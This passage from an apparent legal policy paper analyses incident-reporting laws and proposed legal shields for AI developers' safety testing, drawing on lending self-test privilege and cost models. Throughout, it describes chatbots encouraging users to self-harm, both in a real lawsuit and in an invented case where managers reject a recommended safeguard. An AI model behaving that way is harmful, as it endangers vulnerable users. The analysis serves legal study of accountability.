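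The state might learn of the discovery in other ways. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. They can redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

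California exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public-records law. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may still send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The attorney general can also use a report to show that a developer broke its own published safety framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Private plaintiffs can use the report too, since the act preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law". The act does not address whether a report counts as an admission. Under the ordinary rules of evidence, a plaintiff could offer the report as the developer's own statement, and the developer could dispute what it proves.

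The legislature justified this secrecy by finding that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That reason is unrelated to encouraging candour, which helps explain why the reports are protected only from public release.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Its reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), resemble California's but give developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company cannot delay its report by postponing a formal conclusion.

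The reports are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law, even after the receiving office has passed them to another agency. That office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates no private right to sue over violations of the act, but it preserves existing rights to sue under other laws. It has no rule on whether a report counts as an admission of fault, but it lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, which is useful if a plaintiff treats the report as an admission.

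New York could have received earlier warnings under the original text of its act, which is on the State Senate's website. That text's definition of a safety incident included a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even when nobody had been hurt. The amended act uses almost the same definition as California does.

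The penalties for not reporting an incident may be too small to outweigh a developer's fear of lawsuits. If filing a report raised the chance of losing a $40 million lawsuit by ten percentage points, it would cost the developer $4 million on average, four times California's maximum penalty for not filing. But hiding an incident is also risky, because a jury that learns the developer hid it may award punitive damages.

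### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's incident rules, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cover far more than the American statutes. A developer must report within 10 days of learning that its model led, or probably led, to a person's death. It has 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

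If a death like Adam Raine's happened in the EU, the developer would probably have to report it under the European code, while California's SB 53 would not normally cover it. The European report would also be more useful to a plaintiff, because the developer must eventually include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The developer must also report related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses.

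The code's signatories accept that a developer does not admit "wrongdoing" by reporting a serious incident. This appears in a recital, an introductory statement of principle, and the code is voluntary (Meta declined to sign it in 2025). A national court could follow the recital and still treat the facts in the report as evidence. For example, a root-cause analysis showing that a safeguard failed could greatly help a plaintiff.

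*Article 78* of the European Union's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, along with their own investigations. They can still exchange information with each other and issue warnings. The article does not stop the Commission from using a developer's report against that developer. The Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The law firm Steptoe confirms that the July 2026 amendments to the Act did not postpone the obligations on these models.

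Injured Europeans have less access to companies' files than American plaintiffs, who can use discovery. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let Europeans obtain safety documentation about high-risk AI systems. After the EU dropped the proposal in 2025, Kierans and colleagues thought it was unclear whether plaintiffs would get this information. A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, gives claimants some access for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The directive makes no exception for incident reports, though the court must protect trade secrets.

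### The 2015 cybersecurity act as a model

Congress has already given stronger legal protection to companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages them to exchange "cyber threat indicators", such as the signature of a malicious program or details of a security flaw, with the government and each other. Sharing is voluntary, and companies must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

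Nobody can sue a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in the way the act prescribes. Competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law, which would matter to AI developers that compete for the same customers. Federal and state freedom-of-information laws do not apply to indicators shared with the government. Agencies generally cannot use these indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over those activities, but they can draw on the indicators when writing cybersecurity rules.

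The act protects the sharing of information but not the conduct that the information reveals. If a hospital shares details of an attack that succeeded because the hospital had not updated its software, its patients cannot sue over the sharing. They can sue over the missing update, and the act does not expressly stop them from using the shared details as evidence. The act also does not require a company to do anything about a warning it receives, though a plaintiff might cite the warning to show that an attack was foreseeable.

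This gap would matter more for AI. A cyber threat indicator usually describes what an attacker did, so it often reveals little about the company that shares it. But a red-team finding describes a flaw in the developer's own product, so a law that protected only the act of sharing would do little to reassure a developer that feared negligence suits.

Congress went further in a 2022 law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure. It barred courts from admitting the reports, or any document created solely to prepare one, as evidence. Representative Moran's AI bill uses almost the same wording.

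| Law | Public release | Use in enforcement | Use in private lawsuits | Is a report an admission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Exempt from public-records requests | Not barred | Not barred | Not addressed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Exempt from public-records requests | Not barred; the office must consider telling the attorney general | Not barred | Not addressed |
| EU AI Act and code | Authorities must protect confidential business information | Not barred | Depends on national law | Not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the code |
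| US cybersecurity act of 2015 | Exempt from public-records requests | Mostly barred | No suits over the sharing itself; use as evidence not addressed | Not addressed |

The 2015 act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November until the end of January 2026, then extended it to 30 September 2026, so it covers information shared after that date only if Congress has renewed it again. Information that companies shared while the act was in force stays protected. An AI statute with an expiry date would need a similar rule, because a developer will not send a sensitive finding if the protection might disappear before a lawsuit begins.

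If the act is in force, it would cover some AI findings. A method of tricking an AI agent into leaking a company's passwords could plausibly count as a cyber threat indicator. A finding that a model can explain how to make a toxin would not, because the threat is to people rather than computer systems.

### How a report to a regulator can waive privilege

Privilege depends on confidentiality. If a company cooperates with a government agency by voluntarily showing it a privileged document, most American courts hold that the company has waived the privilege and must also give the document to private plaintiffs who are suing it.

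Companies have asked courts to recognise "selective waiver", which would let them show a document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. One federal appeals court accepted the idea in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), but nearly every other appeals court that has considered it has rejected it.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, refused to preserve privilege for documents shared with the government in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), which arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. A lawyer for the heirs of the character's creators gave privileged documents to federal prosecutors investigating their theft. The prosecutors had agreed not to give the documents to outsiders unless the law required it, but the court held that the heirs' side had still lost the privilege against DC Comics. It reasoned that the privilege exists to help people speak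 freely to their lawyers, that protecting disclosures to the government does not serve this purpose, and that Congress could create such a protection if the country wanted one.

California's courts take a similar view. In *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), a company had shared its lawyers' report on accounting problems with federal investigators under confidentiality agreements. The appeals court held that shareholders suing the company could obtain the report too.

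The risk of waiving privilege affects only some AI documents. An ordinary red-team log was never privileged, so a developer waives nothing by sending it to an agency. Disclosures that the law compels do not usually waive privilege. California and New York require only a "short and plain statement" of an incident, which a developer can write without attaching its lawyers' analysis. The risk is greatest for a developer that ran a test under its lawyers' direction and wants to give officials the full results, which may be what officials most need.

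A legislature can provide by statute that reporting a danger to the government does not waive legal privilege. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, sharing a cyber threat indicator with the federal government does not waive any privilege, and Congress has given banks a similar protection when they send documents to their regulators. The reporting rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such provision. If a state added one, it might not bind a federal judge hearing a federal claim.

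### The federal debate since 2024

NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, considered safe harbours in its March 2024 report on AI accountability. Like Senator Durbin, the organisation Global Partners Digital had doubts about them. It argued that accountability should cover an AI system's whole life cycle and that "liability waivers do not seem appropriate". The Future Society, a nonprofit, warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability.

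These objections concern protecting companies from liability for harm, so they are weaker against a rule that protects only a confidential warning and leaves injured people free to sue with other evidence. NTIA itself suggested that a safe harbour "might also be considered" to help companies share safety information with each other. It wanted affected people and communities to have a say in the design, along with the companies that would benefit.

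The federal government has since moved away from compulsory reporting. A 2023 executive order from President Biden required developers of the largest models to give the government their red-team results. Kolt and colleagues saw the order as one of the regimes to which a liability safe harbour could be added. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. That March, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Even if such an agreement requires members to keep information secret, a court can still order them to produce documents.

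California and New York then required reporting without adding a safe harbour from lawsuits. Moran's bill would provide most of that protection at the federal level.

### Whether earlier warning justifies secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to defend when the information would be much more useful to criminals than to the public. If a model can explain how to make a toxin, publishing the prompts that work would help poisoners but wouldn't help ordinary people protect themselves. Officials, however, can ask for more tests, warn other developers and press for a delay to the launch. Secrecy is harder to defend when a chatbot encourages self-harm in long conversations, because parents who know about the flaw can take the chatbot away from their children the same day, probably long before an agency acts.

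The American reporting laws concentrate on catastrophic risks, so they mostly apply secrecy where it is easiest to justify. But they set no date for making individual reports public. Instead, California will publish a yearly summary of anonymised incidents from January 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. There may be too few companies for these summaries to work well. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter expected about 5 to 15 developers to fall under its rules. With so few developers, a summary detailed enough to be useful may identify the company, especially if journalists have already covered the incident.

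A confidential warning is also worth little if officials cannot act on it. Kolt and colleagues say the receiving agency needs technical competence, legal authority, good information security and independence. The leaders of the EU drafting group thought the AI Office was short of staff and urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. An understaffed agency might leave an alarming report unread, and the public would not know to complain. Officials also have to rely on the developer's account unless they have another source, such as outside evaluators working inside the company.

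It is uncertain how much additional warning comes from keeping reports secret. Where reporting is compulsory, developers must file either way, so secrecy mainly affects how frank the reports are. Secrecy should matter more for voluntary reports of dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, which the California and New York incident rules mostly do not cover. The yearly summaries will not show how much secrecy helps, because they cannot include incidents that developers failed to report.

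Exempting a developer's report from public-records laws protects the developer from bad publicity, but not from having to hand over the report in a lawsuit. If fear of lawsuits is the main obstacle to sharing, the exemption keeps information from the public without removing that obstacle. Barring the report's use as evidence would address the fear more directly, and would not require keeping the danger secret from users.

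Temporary secrecy would harm the public less than permanent secrecy. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often give the manufacturer 90 days to fix it before they publish. A reporting law could similarly keep a finding confidential until the developer fixed the problem or a deadline passed, and then require the agency to publish it without any instructions that would help an attacker. Some developers would report less if they knew publication would follow. For a flaw like the chatbot's, the deadline should be short, because users remain at risk while they wait.

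## Good faith, repair and other conditions

A developer can publish a model card or send officials a confidential report without making its model safer. A legislature that wants more than disclosure in return for a legal shield can require the developer to test honestly and repair the problems it finds. American lenders have had a shield with conditions like these since the 1990s.

### The self-test privilege in lending

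The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. If a bank suspects that its loan officers discourage Black customers from applying, it can send in pairs of testers, one Black and one white, with similar invented finances, and compare how the officers treat them. The results would be very useful to a customer suing the bank.

In 1996 Congress made the results of lenders' self-tests privileged. Neither a credit applicant nor a government agency can obtain or use them in a case or investigation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The privilege applies only if the lender ran the test to check its own compliance with the act and has taken or is taking "appropriate corrective action" on any possible violation.

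Congress left regulators to define a self-test. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, the lender must design and use the test specifically to check compliance. The test must also create information that cannot be obtained from loan files or other transaction records. Sending in testers or surveying real applicants qualifies, but statistically analysing past loans or collecting data required by law does not.

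The privilege covers the results, any analysis or opinions about them, and drafts. An applicant who sues can still find out that the bank ran a test, when it did so, which loans it examined and what method it used.

The duty to repair begins when the results show that a violation probably occurred. The lender must then identify the likely cause, work out how far the problem extends, and take steps reasonably likely to remedy both the cause and the effects. If this work is unfinished, the lender can still claim the privilege if it has a plan and a way to show progress. It owes a remedy to any real applicant whom the test identifies as a probable victim, but it need not search old files for others. It must act even if the mistreated applicants were only testers.

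A lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any part of the results to an applicant, an agency or the public, or if it uses them to defend itself. It must keep its records of the test for 25 months, and it loses the privilege if it cannot produce them when a judge needs to check its claim to the privilege. Once a court has found a violation or the lender has admitted one, the other side can use privileged results, but only to help set the penalty or remedy. The privilege does not apply in a suit brought only under a state's lending law.

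Most lenders that commented on the draft rules wanted the privilege to also cover reviews of their loan files. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997) explains why the Board refused. Bank regulators had told the Board that most large banks already reviewed their files without a privilege, so a broader rule might hide those reviews from examiners and plaintiffs without producing many new ones. The Board admitted that this was difficult to know. The Justice Department preferred to start with a narrow privilege and study its effects before considering a wider one.

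### How much lenders use it

There appears to be no count of how often lenders have claimed the privilege, but they seem to run few of the tests it covers. In 2009, Federal Reserve officials told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that few lenders used testers or similar checks. That does not prove that the privilege failed, because the tests themselves have drawbacks. The Federal Trade Commission tried using testers in the early 1990s and found them costly and the results inconclusive, partly because the pairs of testers were hard to match.

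The industry blamed the narrow definition. BankersOnline's *How Safe Are Safe Harbors?* criticised regulators in 1997 for protecting only mystery shopping and customer surveys. Two years later, the Board proposed letting lenders record the race and sex of people who applied for loans other than mortgages. According to the Federal Register (2003), some commenters said they would probably not collect this information unless the privilege covered it. This suggests that a privilege can affect what companies choose to learn, though the commenters were asking for more protection.

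Lenders also do a lot of testing that the privilege probably does not cover. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors for *The Fair Lending Model*. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team. These teams routinely check whether a lending model treats groups of borrowers differently, apparently using data the lender already holds. The interviewees said they did this mainly because government examiners expected it, and that they worried less about private lawsuits. One lawyer said that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk, which is the concern behind safe harbours. But the paper does not give the privilege as a reason why lenders test.

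### Which AI tests would qualify

Red-teaming fits the lending definition well because neither the prompts nor the model's replies exist until somebody runs the test. A red-teamer who pretends to be a suicidal teenager does much the same as a tester who pretends to want a mortgage. Surveys that ask users whether they have become dependent on a chatbot would also create new information, as would surveys like the ones in which Meta asked teenagers about unwanted sexual advances.

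An analysis of existing user logs would probably not qualify. OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning came from existing conversations. The scores that its software gave Adam Raine's messages are also ordinary business records. If a developer replays old conversations through a new model, the lending rule would probably protect the new replies but not the original conversations.

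The main reason to leave log analysis out of the shield is that the logs exist anyway and a plaintiff can analyse them. This reason is less convincing for AI than for lending. A family can get its own child's conversations, but it would have to fight for access to millions of other people's and then pay experts to study them. Log analysis may also be the best way to learn how a model affects ordinary users over months or years. A shield that covered red-teaming but not log analysis would make gradual harms relatively riskier for the developer to study, and Wagner's theory already predicts too little research on those harms.

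The Board's reasoning also counts against protecting much of the red-teaming that developers do now. The Board refused to protect file reviews because large banks were already doing them, and the leading AI developers already red-team their models before launch. A legislature that followed the Board would protect only tests that developers rarely run, such as long studies of a single suspected danger. It would then need to update the list of protected tests as testing practices changed.

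Other parts of the definition would need rewriting. A lender tests its compliance with a particular statute, but negligence law has no list of requirements that a developer could test against. An AI statute could cover tests designed to find out whether a model can cause certain kinds of harm. It would also have to define which tests are voluntary. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them choose much of its content. If a developer promises a test in its framework, a plaintiff could argue that the test is now compulsory and therefore not protected.

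### Defining good faith

The lending rule does not depend on whether a lender acted in good faith. Proposals for AI often use the phrase, but most of the available definitions concern researchers outside the companies. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a model policy from a company that runs programmes rewarding people who find software flaws, requires researchers to test in a way designed to avoid harm and to use their findings "primarily to promote the security or safety" of the system or its users. Refusing to hand over a finding unless paid, or copying the system to build a rival product, may count as bad faith.

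Anthropic's disclosure policy is stricter. It covers researchers who test "for the sole purpose" of identifying a vulnerability they can report, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Longpre and colleagues rely more on procedure and would protect researchers who follow the rules for disclosing flaws.

If a safe harbour required safety to be the sole purpose of the research, no developer could qualify, because developers always test partly to sell a product. Even a primary-purpose requirement would be difficult to apply to a company, because a red-teamer may sincerely want to find dangers while an executive plans to ignore them. A court would have to decide whose motives count, and the plaintiff would then ask for emails about those motives, which are among the documents the developer hoped to protect.

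A procedural definition of good faith avoids most of this. Before testing, the developer would write down which danger it was looking for, which version of the model it would use and what would count as a failure. It would keep every result, including those from tests it stopped early, and send them to someone with the authority to delay the release. A judge could use dated records to check that the developer had followed these steps.

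A company can follow such a procedure without wanting to find anything. One engineer told Black and colleagues that many lenders want "a credible performance" of searching for less discriminatory models, mainly to satisfy the regulator. Some refused to accept any loss of accuracy, which made the search unlikely to succeed. An AI developer could similarly run easy tests and record them perfectly. The lending statute reduces this risk by requiring regulators to define a self-test as one extensive enough to determine how well the lender complies. Under a similar requirement, a developer that sold a chatbot for long conversations but tested it only with single questions might not qualify for the safe harbour.

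### Proving it to a judge

A party that claims a privilege normally has to prove that it applies. The same rule makes sense for an AI shield, because the developer has the records and the plaintiff does not. But the plaintiff needs some way to challenge the claim without reading the documents. Under lending law, the challenger gets the basic facts about the test, and a judge can read the rest in private (*in camera* review).

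A recent dispute over Meta's research shows how unpredictable private review can be. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the District is using its consumer protection law to sue Meta in D.C. Superior Court. Meta handed over four internal documents, then demanded them back as privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams read them and described researchers passing on advice from Meta's lawyers to "remove" or "block" parts of their work on teenagers because it could hurt the company in lawsuits and investigations.

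In October 2025 Williams ruled that Meta could not withhold the documents. Attorney-client privilege does not cover advice that helps a client commit a crime, a fraud or, in her reading, other serious misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had done so.

Two courts in California considered the same four documents in January 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion to Williams's. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports the federal ruling, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta's appeal against Williams's order, describes both. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees and found that the research still existed in the versions from before and after the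 lawyers' advice. A state judge in Los Angeles held that lawyers may advise on the direction of research as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. In July the District's highest court declined to intervene, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). That standard is hard for Meta to meet, so the decision does not endorse Williams's reasoning.

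The judges disagreed partly because they considered different evidence. According to the Chamber, Williams refused to consider the employees' statements. A statute for AI tests could require the judge to hear from both sides before ruling, and specify whether a developer acts in bad faith when its lawyers narrow a study. The Chamber points out that lawyers routinely ask staff not to present one person's speculation as the company's conclusion, which seems reasonable. Removing a result because a plaintiff might use it is much harder to reconcile with honest testing, even if the original version still exists.

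A developer has to decide whether to test long before any judge reads its files. If it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a judge will find fault with its procedure, the protection is worth considerably less to it. This is a strong argument for conditions that a developer can confirm it has met when it runs the test.

### How much repair is enough

Lenders also wanted certainty, and many asked the Federal Reserve Board to accept any repair that reflected reasonable business judgement. The Board refused because each lender would then decide whether it had met the condition, and people who wanted the results could hardly challenge that decision. Instead, a judge decides case by case and may conclude that a lender should have done more.

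The lending standard, which requires action reasonably likely to remedy the cause and effects of a problem, is hard to apply to AI models. A bank can retrain a loan officer or rewrite a policy, but the engineers of the earlier hypothetical chatbot may not know why its safeguards fail in long conversations. Retraining might reduce the failures from 20% of those conversations to 4% without eliminating them.

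A legislature could set a maximum failure rate, but the rate depends on how hard the test is, and the developer usually chooses the test. It could instead have the judge ask whether the repair was reasonable given its cost and the remaining danger. That is close to the question the jury must answer in a negligence case, so the judge would have to decide much of the case to rule on one piece of evidence. The shield would also mainly help developers that the judge already thought careful, though they might still value it as protection against a jury's hindsight.

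A more practical condition would require a measured improvement and limits on the remaining danger. The developer would have to show in a retest that the repair substantially reduced failures, using prompts the engineers had not trained the model on. It would then have to limit users' exposure to the remaining flaw, for instance by ending risky conversations sooner or keeping the feature away from children. A developer that could do neither would have to withdraw the feature to keep its legal protection.

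The threshold for action would also have to change. A lender must act when a violation is more likely than not. A model with a 2% chance of helping someone make a biological weapon would not meet that threshold, but few people would want its developer to do nothing. For severe harms, a much lower probability should trigger the duty to repair.

The deadline for repair should depend on whether people are already using the model. A developer can delay a launch until the repair is finished, but after launch every week of delay exposes users to a known danger. Suppose a tester finds the chatbot's flaw on 1 March, retraining will take until June, and a user dies in April. If the developer needed only a plan and some progress, as a lender does, it could leave the chatbot unchanged until June and keep its legal protection. The statute could require temporary measures within days, such as a cap on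 conversation length, followed by a lasting repair. The 60 days that Texas and Colorado allow for curing a violation would be far too long for a danger like this one.

Engineers also need to see the test results for the models they are repairing. Some lenders keep the results of discrimination tests from the staff who build their models, because they worry about giving those staff information on race. Black and colleagues quote an engineer who said that the model builders "would just be told to change the model" without knowing how. A legal shield for AI developers would cause the same problem if they lost it by sharing results too widely inside the company. It should let them share test results with everyone who works on the repair.

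### When a repair condition discourages testing

In the earlier example, a shield made testing and a $5 million repair worthwhile for the developer. Suppose the repair costs $20 million instead. As before, the expected harm is $100 million without a repair and $40 million with one, and the developer's chance of paying is 0.3 if the record stays out of court and 0.9 if it is used there.

If a developer with an unconditional shield already knows of the flaw and leaves it alone, it expects to pay 0.3 × $100 million, or $30 million. If it repairs the flaw, it expects to pay $20 million + 0.3 × $40 million, or $32 million. It therefore leaves the flaw alone, even though the repair would prevent $60 million of harm.

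If the law shields only developers that repair, leaving the flaw in place costs the developer 0.9 × $100 million, or $90 million. Repairing it still costs $32 million in total, so the developer repairs it.

| Developer's expected cost, in $ millions | Unconditional shield | Shield only for developers that repair |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a known flaw | 30 | 90 |
| Repair a known flaw | 32 | 32 |
| Test, then take the cheaper option if there is a flaw | 7.0 | 7.4 |
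| Do not test | 6.0 | 6.0 |

But the developer first has to decide whether to test. With the condition, testing costs $1 million + 0.2 × $32 million, or $7.4 million, against $6 million for not testing. The condition ensures that the developer repairs a flaw it knows about, but it also makes testing more expensive.

In this example the developer would not test under the unconditional shield either, since that would cost $7 million. The extra $0.4 million matters only if the developer has another reason to test. If a customer would pay $1.2 million more for a tested model, the developer would test under the unconditional shield but not under the conditional one. But it would not repair the flaw after that test, so its users would be no safer. The condition mostly discourages tests whose results the developer would have ignored. Those tests could still be valuable if the developer shared the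 results or if someone later found a cheaper repair.

The condition does not discourage testing for flaws that are cheap to repair. In the example, if the repair costs less than $13 million, the developer tests and repairs under either shield. If it costs between $60 million and $78 million, the developer must pay under the condition for a repair that costs more than the harm it prevents. This is a good reason to require reasonable repairs rather than all possible ones.

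If a repair costs $20 million, the law could make testing worthwhile by cutting the chance that a developer pays after repairing to below 12.5%. Keeping the record out of court cannot cut it that far, because victims in the example win 30% of the time without the record. The legislature would have to limit liability directly. Alternatively, courts could raise the chance that a developer that did not test has to pay, from 30% to just over 37%. This would not take any evidence away from victims.

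### Warnings that managers overrule

Suppose that, in the earlier hypothetical, managers launch the chatbot on time despite the analyst's recommendation to delay, and a user dies. Under lending law, an analyst's opinion about a test counts as part of the test. The opinion is privileged if the lender made an adequate repair, even one the analyst did not recommend. Otherwise, the other side can obtain it.

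This would be a sensible starting point for AI. Safety staff disagree with each other, so managers have to overrule some of them. An engineer told Black and colleagues that an executive at a lender may decide a less discriminatory model is not worth its cost and accept the legal risk. If every overruled objection could reach a jury, managers might ask people to raise objections in person or stop hiring people who object. When managers chose a different repair and a retest showed that it worked, the analyst's memo is weak evidence of whether the company was careless.

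Protecting the memo makes little sense if the managers did nothing, because it would remove the fear of court that, according to Casper, makes managers act on written warnings. A statute could require a manager with authority over the launch to answer each serious objection in writing, with reasons. Lawyers might soon draft all the answers, so protection should also require an adequate repair.

A compromise for objections that are hard to classify could follow the lending rule on penalties. The jury could first decide, without seeing the memo, whether the developer was negligent, and then see the memo when considering punitive damages. Families with little other evidence would not benefit, because they would lose before the jury considered punitive damages.

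An employee who believes that managers are ignoring a danger must also be free to report it. The statute should say that the shield limits only what a court may hear, does not make test results secret, and gives the company no right to punish or sue someone who takes the results to the authorities. California's SB 53 already protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but a chatbot that encourages self-harm would not normally count as a catastrophic risk.

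It is less clear how a leak should affect the privilege. Under the lending statute, the privilege ends if "any person with lawful access" to the results voluntarily discloses them. Some commenters asked the Federal Reserve Board to count only disclosures the lender had authorised, but the Board left the question to the courts. BankersOnline complained that a disgruntled employee could forfeit the whole bank's protection. An AI developer facing that risk would probably let fewer people see its results, which would make repairs harder.

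An AI statute could instead let a plaintiff use leaked results to ask the judge to check whether the developer had repaired the flaw adequately. If it had, the plaintiff could not use the log to prove fault, even if newspapers had printed it. If it had not, the plaintiff could use both the log and the employee's warning. The leak would then help injured people when the employee was right that the company had failed to act, but an angry employee could not end the company's legal protection merely by leaking the log.

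### Citing good tests and hiding bad ones

A developer that relies on its tests in court, as OpenAI has done in Raine, should not be able to withhold the rest. Suppose a flawed model has a 50% chance of passing each of five independent tests. The chance that it passes at least one is 97%, so a developer that could choose which results to show could nearly always give the jury a favourable one.

A lender loses the privilege for a test if it discloses any of the results as a defence, though it may mention that the test took place. The regulation does not specify whether the lender also loses the privilege for its other tests. This would be a serious gap for AI, because developers run many versions of the same test. A developer that cites a test in its defence should lose the shield for all its tests of the same danger on that model and on earlier versions. It should not have to reveal its research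 on biological weapons because it cited a test on self-harm. It should also have to decide whether to cite a test before the plaintiff's experts finish their work, so that it cannot produce a favourable one at the last minute.

Developers also cite their tests outside court. In the District of Columbia case, the government argued that Meta had given up its privilege through public statements. A senior executive had denied in 2021 that the company commissioned research and then hid results it disliked. Judge Williams rejected the government's argument because Meta had neither made the statement to gain an advantage in litigation nor revealed any privileged communication. Under the same approach, an AI developer could advertise its rigorous testing and still withhold the results.

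The lending rule is stricter about publishing results. A lender can announce that it ran a test and keep the privilege, but loses it by publishing any of the results. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer could safely say that it had tested how its chatbot responds to self-harm. If it published a failure rate, as OpenAI did in the GPT-5 system card, it would lose the privilege for the whole test. Developers would therefore have a reason to publish vaguer system cards.

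A better rule would let anyone use the published figures but would still shield the rest of the test, unless the developer relied on those figures in its defence. People who claim that the developer deceived them should also be able to see the unpublished results, since they cannot otherwise show that its public statements were false.

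## What injured people and the public would lose

Conditions such as good faith and repair limit which developers a safe harbour protects. But a developer can test honestly, repair most of a flaw and still release a model that injures someone. The injured person then bears much of the burden of that protection, to a degree that depends on its form.

### One injury under four rules

Suppose a company is about to release a companion chatbot, which people use mainly for friendship or romance. Its red team holds 1,000 long conversations while posing as lonely or depressed users, and in 80 of them the chatbot encourages self-harm. The company adds software that detects such replies and ends the conversation, and in a retest the number falls to 20. An analyst reports that the remaining failures come late in very long conversations, and recommends ending every conversation at 200 messages until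 engineers can retrain the model. Managers reject the limit because it would annoy their most devoted users. Four months after release, the chatbot encourages a 19-year-old to harm herself, 600 messages into a conversation. She survives with a permanent brain injury, and her family sues on her behalf.

Courts have so far been willing to hear claims like this under ordinary law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. The judge allowed claims for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death to go ahead, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The recent legal victories against Big Tech are promising* notes. In California, AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.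 They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, according to a California Legislature analysis.

The family starts with the chat history. In discovery it gets the log, the retest, the analyst's report and the managers' emails. The log makes foreseeability easy to prove because it records the same kind of harm before the release. Breach is less certain. The company cut the failures by three-quarters, which a jury might find reasonable, but it rejected a simple precaution its own analyst had recommended.

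The chat history shows what the chatbot did, but the family must also show that the company's carelessness caused the injury, which can be difficult. If the company's only fault was running too few tests, the family would have to show that more tests would have led it to change the chatbot or delay the release. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI developers, considers this a serious obstacle. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In the invented case, the analyst's report makes causation easier to show, because the limit it recommended would have ended the conversation 400 messages earlier.

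The family could win punitive damages if it can show that a senior manager knew about the remaining failures and consciously disregarded the danger. The company's best defence is that it added a safeguard.

Now suppose a use restriction lets the family see test records and internal warnings, but not use them to prove carelessness or recklessness. The family's lawyers learn as much as they would under ordinary law. At trial, they have to prove foreseeability from published research, users' complaints and earlier lawsuits, and there are plenty of these for this danger. Their expert can repeat the red team's prompts, tell the jury how often the chatbot fails and explain that a message limit would have been a reasonable precaution. They can use the log to prove causation, for instance by showing that failures come late in conversations.

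But the jury will not hear that an analyst recommended the limit and managers refused, so the missing limit may look like an oversight. Punitive damages remain possible, but the family would need to prove recklessness with documents that the statute does not cover, such as an email about lost revenue that does not mention the tests.

Under a full privilege, the family has the chat history, whatever the company has published, and a list showing that somebody wrote a report on long conversations shortly before the release. It can prove foreseeability about as well as under the use restriction. Breach is harder to prove, because the family's expert has to find the flaw without the red team's prompts. The expert may also never learn that the failures happen late in conversations, and so may not suggest a message limit. The family will then struggle to name a precaution that would have prevented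 the injury. It has little chance of punitive damages unless a former employee talks or a document leaks.

Immunity defeats the claim whatever the family can prove. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) used a similar example against the first version of that bill. If a certified companion chatbot encouraged users to kill themselves, a victim's family could not sue, even though a separate chatbot bill would have given it that right. SB 813's exception for intentional misconduct would not help in the invented case, because the company did not intend the injury. An exception for recklessness would give the family some chance of winning, and of receiving punitive damages. But a judge might dismiss the case before discovery unless the family could allege facts suggesting recklessness, and most of those facts would be in files it had not yet seen.

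| | Ordinary law | Use restriction | Full privilege | Immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
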